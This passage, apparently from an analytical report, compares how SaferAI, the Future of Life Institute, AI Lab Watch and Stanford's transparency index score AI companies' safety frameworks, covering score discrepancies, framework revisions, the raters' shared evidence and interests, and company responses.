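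The pause commitment alone must be worth less, because it is one of four main elements that Stelling and colleagues describe in this part of a framework. The others are the warning signs, the targets for safeguards and the reasons why meeting the targets keeps the risk acceptable. If the four counted equally, the pause commitment would be worth about 4% of the total. Anthropic would then lose 2 points by dropping it entirely if its mark for that element had been 50%, or 4 points if the mark had been perfect.

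Anthropic's mark might not drop to zero, because the company still promises to delay while it has a lead. If the mark fell from 50% to 25%, Anthropic would lose 1 point.

A loss of 2 points would put Anthropic behind OpenAI, which it led by 34% to 33% in SaferAI's paper. But the loss would also be easy to offset. If the Risk Reports and outside review raised Anthropic's governance score from 49% to 57%, its total would rise by 2 points. SaferAI could therefore have fully counted the withdrawal of the pause commitment and still given Anthropic the same total as before.

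## Whether the raters agree and how independent they are

SaferAI's paper puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. But AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind about four times Meta's score, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has ranked Google DeepMind above Meta in every edition of its index.

| Company | SaferAI, frameworks | FLI, frameworks, July 2025 | FLI, frameworks, December 2025 | AI Lab Watch, overall, July 2025 |
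|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C | C+ (2.65) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | C+ (2.55) | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | D+ (1.62) | 5% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | D+ | C+ (2.45) | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D+ (1.50) | 3% |

### Why Meta comes out ahead only at SaferAI

Most of the gap comes from differences in what the raters count. On the AI Lab Watch (2025) scorecard, Google DeepMind led Meta by 16 points. Risk assessment, which mostly covers the tests a company runs on its models, accounted for 7.6 of those points (a 28-point lead weighted at 27%). Published safety research and help for outside researchers accounted for another 3.9, and SaferAI counts neither.

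Stelling and colleagues discuss the discrepancy and conclude that the ratings "complement rather than contradict each other". They credit Meta with more explicit risk modelling and more detailed plans for monitoring models after release. They fault Google DeepMind for discretionary language, citing its looser wording on updating safety cases as an example. That example is poor because Google DeepMind scored 75% on the criterion this wording affects, the highest mark of all twelve companies, while Meta scored 50%. Meta's lead comes from elsewhere, including risk modelling, where its 41% was also the highest mark. Across SaferAI's four groups, Meta is ahead by 6 points in risk analysis, 4 in governance and 1 in risk identification, and behind by 7 in risk treatment, for an average lead of one point.

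FLI's grades for its framework domain are more comparable to SaferAI's ratings than FLI's overall scores are. In July 2025, the FLI panel gave both companies a D+ in that domain. It also sorted the five companies into the same two tiers as SaferAI, with Anthropic and OpenAI on top and the other three close together below them. The two raters diverged only in December, when the panel gave Google DeepMind a C+ for version 3.0 of its framework.

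### Revisions that two raters scored

Raters who give a framework different scores could still agree on whether a revision made it better or worse. A strict rater might give a framework 20% and a lenient one 60%, and both would lower their scores if the company loosened it. Only three revisions, all from the summer of 2025, allow even a rough test of this. SaferAI rescored two of the companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, for its paper, using the same rubric as in July.

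| Revision | SaferAI, total | FLI, frameworks | AI Lab Watch, risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta 1.1 (14 July) | No separate comparison | D+ to D+ | 1% to 6% |
| xAI Risk Management Framework (20 August) | 18% to 16% | D+ to D+ | 1% to 6% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 (22 September) | 20% to 20% | D+ to C+ | Updates had stopped |

We can learn little from Meta's revision. AI Lab Watch gave no reason for raising Meta's score, and a D+ covers a range of 0.4 grade points, so a modest change in either direction could leave the grade the same.

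The raters' written comments on xAI agree more than their scores do. In its February draft, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some cases. In August, it changed both commitments to things it "may" do. Stelling and colleagues lowered several marks as a result. They also point out that xAI removed the draft's capability thresholds a month after releasing Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded those thresholds. Stein-Perlman also disliked the new framework, but xAI's score on his site went up.

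Google DeepMind's revision is the most informative, because SaferAI and FLI disagreed about it. SaferAI marked down the new threshold definitions. Version 2.0 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of a dangerous acceleration of AI research, whereas version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". Version 3.0 also merged two cyberattack thresholds into one and newly allowed the company to consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. The total stayed at 20%, so other marks must have risen. Google DeepMind was now the only company to cover all four kinds of risk that SaferAI looks for, which may have helped.

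FLI's panel raised the framework's grade by at least 0.76 after the same revision. Part of that rise probably came from more generous grading, since Anthropic's framework grade rose by at least 0.36 and OpenAI's by at least 0.26 in the same months, though neither company had revised its framework. But Anthropic's grade rose by at most 0.65, which is still less than 0.76, so the panel seems to have preferred version 3.0. SaferAI found no net change, and all its published examples are of weakening. The argument that the ratings complement each other doesn't apply here, because both raters scored the framework and used the same four headings.

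An earlier disagreement between FLI and SaferAI looks sharper but is less informative. *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*, from Tom's Guide, reports that FLI's first edition gave Anthropic a D+ for its framework and Google DeepMind a D-. By July 2025 those grades had risen to a C and a D+, while SaferAI's converted scores for both companies had fallen. Both raters had rewritten their criteria in between, so the opposite movements are no evidence about the companies' revisions to their frameworks.

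### Shared headings and shared evidence

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published their ratings on the same day in July 2025, and Semafor wrote that SaferAI's report "aligns with" FLI's. FLI also featured SaferAI's ratings alongside its own in its newsletter (Future of Life Institute 2025). But the two sets of ratings were not fully independent. FLI had just adopted SaferAI's four headings for its framework domain, and the grading sheets it gave its experts included SaferAI's percentage marks. The matching tiers in that edition are therefore weak evidence that either set of ratings is correct.

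The arrangement continued in 2026. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) acknowledges using SaferAI's indicators and evidence that SaferAI's staff "kindly provided", and says that its own reviewers did all the scoring. For its existential safety domain, FLI started with AI Lab Watch's list of companies' technical safety research and added newer papers and companies that the list had not covered. SaferAI also borrows from AI Lab Watch, which Stelling and colleagues cite for the point about Grok 4 and xAI's abandoned thresholds.

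This saves a lot of duplicated work, and the raters are open about it, but one rater's oversight can become another's. In an invented example, two raters each misjudge the direction of a revision one time in four. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about one time in sixteen. If every mistake comes from a passage missing from their common evidence, both will be wrong one time in four, and the second rater adds nothing. SaferAI and FLI must fall somewhere in between, since the dispute over Google DeepMind's version 3.0 shows that FLI's experts don't simply follow SaferAI.

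That also makes their disagreements more interesting than their agreements. Both raters used the same headings, so a different choice of topics can't explain opposite verdicts. More likely, they weighed new material against lost precision differently, or an expert who was free to judge quality was impressed by something that isn't counted in SaferAI's checklist.

### The raters' own interests

SaferAI "contributed to the process of writing" the framework of G42, an Emirati company, and then ranked the company third, with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose the contribution in their footnotes but don't say there what it was or whether the people involved also scored the framework.

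G42's rank depends on its governance score of 38%, which was second only to Anthropic's 49%. It scored 90% each for having a management committee on AI risk, for yearly outside audits, and for sharing information with governments and other companies. In the other three groups, G42 averaged 20%, behind Meta and Google DeepMind at 23%.

None of this proves favouritism. A company that takes a rater's advice ought to do well on that rater's test, and SaferAI publishes its reasoning, so a sceptic can compare G42's marks with other companies'. The paper gives G42's mark for internal audit as 10% in one passage and 25% in two others, but the difference is far too small to affect the ranking. A score from another rater would be a better check, but neither FLI nor AI Lab Watch covers G42. SaferAI's position is also unusual because it helped draft the G42 document it marked and helped set the standard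 for marking it. Three of the paper's authors, including Campos, helped write the ideal risk management process from which the criteria come.

FLI has a political interest in the ratings, because it has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and uses the index to make the case. In December 2025 Tegmark told Fortune (2025) that reviewers found it "jarring" that companies pursuing superintelligence lacked a plan to manage it safely. In July 2026 he said the companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Two of the 37 indicators are closely related to FLI's own activities. One records whether a company answered FLI's survey, and the other records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. With equal weights, the two would make up about 3% of the overall score.

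The panel leans the same way. Axios noted that Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj share serious concerns about advanced AI. Another panelist, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and one of the indicators covers how companies lobby on it. FLI says it chose its experts for their knowledge and lack of conflicts of interest. They may well have no financial conflicts, but a campaigner can still have a stake in the result.

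Bias of this kind should affect the level of grades more than changes in them, because a panel's severity cancels out between two editions if it stays constant. A campaign could still distort the comparison by creating pressure to find decline. The July 2026 framework grades are evidence against this, because the panel raised Anthropic's and Meta's grades even though FLI's main message was that companies had retreated from their promises. The grades also show no sign of favour towards Elon Musk, an early supporter of FLI according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*, since his company xAI got an F.

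FLI tries to limit bias by publishing its evidence and searching for information on every company in the same way. It keeps individual grades secret, which may shield the experts from pressure but also stops readers from checking whether the campaigners on the panel grade more harshly than the other experts.

Stein-Perlman stated on AI Lab Watch that he worried about AI causing an existential catastrophe, and he chose criteria that reflected this concern. Because he worked alone, the main safeguard against bias in his ratings was that he disclosed the concern openly.

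### A transparency index with the same problem

Researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models have had the same difficulty outside safety policy. Their 2025 report, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scores AI developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about matters such as training data, models and the effects of their products. The mean score fell from 58 to 41 in December 2025, but the researchers had also changed the indicators for the first time that year. They added topics, paid more attention to companies' practices, and made several existing items stricter so that only useful disclosures would count.

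Stanford CRFM reports that companies scored worse but warns that not all of them became less transparent. It does not state in its summary how much of the 17-point drop came from the new indicators.

Some of the fall has nothing to do with them. Four of the 13 companies were new to the index, and they scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Leaving them out gives

(13 × 41 − 86) / 9 ≈ 50

so the newcomers account for about half of the fall. The other 8 points combine the stricter indicators, the loss of companies that dropped out after 2024, any real decline in openness, and weaker cooperation. All nine returning companies had prepared their own reports in 2024. In 2025 the researchers had to prepare the first reports for Anthropic and Mistral themselves, and Mistral lost 37 points, more than any other company.

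The changes were very uneven. Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14, four companies lost fewer than 10, and IBM and Writer gained. Changes to the test could explain this unevenness even if the companies did not change. A stricter indicator lowers scores most for companies that used to pass it narrowly, and a new topic can raise the score of a company that already disclosed it. When FLI changed its indicators in July 2025, the transparency scores of its leading companies rose sharply, the opposite of what happened at Stanford.

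### Writing to the rubric or obeying the law

Several companies now publish longer and more detailed frameworks than they did in 2024, and some of their scores have risen. The companies may be adding whatever the raters reward, or they may be producing the documents that the law now requires.

SaferAI has made it easy for companies to write their frameworks to fit its rubric, because with each mark Stelling and colleagues suggest how the company could improve. They accept that public ratings may encourage companies to make promises mainly for their reputation. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest mark went to a company outside the five leading developers. One explanation Stelling and colleagues consider is that companies can publish ambitious promises more easily when they are under less pressure to carry them out.

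FLI's survey is the clearest case of companies responding to a rater. Companies earn credit for answering it, and no law requires them to. The number that answered rose from two of six in the first edition to five of nine in the fourth. Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He would like this to be true, but the response rate gives the claim some support, although it is evidence about disclosure rather than changes to frameworks.

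The law is the better explanation for frameworks. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that companies can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code requires companies to have a framework that meets set criteria and to always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Anthropic's compliance framework covers exactly these four. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework two months after the code was published. The Future of Life Institute itself links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching deadlines in the US and EU.

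The law and the rubrics share many requirements. Stelling and colleagues note that their criteria resemble parts of the EU code, which requires measurable limits on acceptable risk, safety margins and models of how harm could occur. FLI prints the code's requirements next to the evidence its experts grade. A company could therefore raise its scores by following its lawyers' advice, without reading a rubric.

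The details that only one side asks for are more revealing. SaferAI's ideal statement of risk tolerance gives both a size of harm and a probability, for example less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. California's law defines only the size, and Anthropic's compliance framework closely follows its figures. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) records no numerical probability to go with them, so Anthropic seems to have supplied the number that the law uses but not the probability that SaferAI wants. SaferAI and the EU code both call for open-ended testing for unexpected dangers, but neither incentive has worked there. FLI found no specific measure in either of Anthropic's documents for identifying new kinds of risk before release.

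Legal duties could also explain why frameworks became longer while promises to pause became weaker. If a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to describe its procedures at length and promise as little as possible. Trying to score well on the rubric would not explain the weaker promises, since SaferAI gives marks for a pause commitment. But Anthropic gave other reasons for withdrawing its promise, mainly competition and the difficulty of measuring risk, so liability is at most a partial explanation. Neither legal duties nor trying to score well can explain why Anthropic's and OpenAI's framework grades rose between July and December 2025, when their documents stayed the same.

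### What the companies say

Google DeepMind has objected most often. In July 2025 it made the same complaint about FLI's grades as about SaferAI's ratings. *AI firms ‘unprepared’ for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns* quotes the company as saying that its approach to safety "extends well beyond what's captured".

This objection plainly applies to SaferAI, which had stopped counting research and model cards. It is less convincing against the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which counts both and had invited Google DeepMind to describe anything it hadn't published. FLI (2025) recorded no survey response from the company that July. The company responded in time for the December edition, and its overall score rose by 0.32, though the panel and some indicators had also changed. AI Lab Watch gave more credit for research than either of the others and ranked Google DeepMind second.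 The objection therefore explains much of why the company's scores differ between raters. It is a weaker explanation for a fall in a framework score, unless the company has moved a commitment from its framework to a document the rater ignores.

When FLI published its December grades, Google DeepMind said it would "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities". xAI sent The Philadelphia Inquirer what looked like an automated reply: "Legacy media lies." The other six companies did not immediately respond. Neither Google DeepMind nor xAI disputed a particular grade in its reply.

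Mistral made a more specific complaint in 2026, after finishing last. It told Axios that FLI's approach penalises companies that release their models openly, since their customers decide how to adapt a model and which safety controls to add. Mistral has a point about some indicators. One covers whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard to do once anyone can download the model. Openness can help on other scorecards, such as Stanford's index, where the five developers of open models outscored the eight developers of closed ones on average. But Mistral got an F for its safety framework because it had not published the one it promised in Seoul in 2024, and Meta wrote a framework while also releasing models openly.
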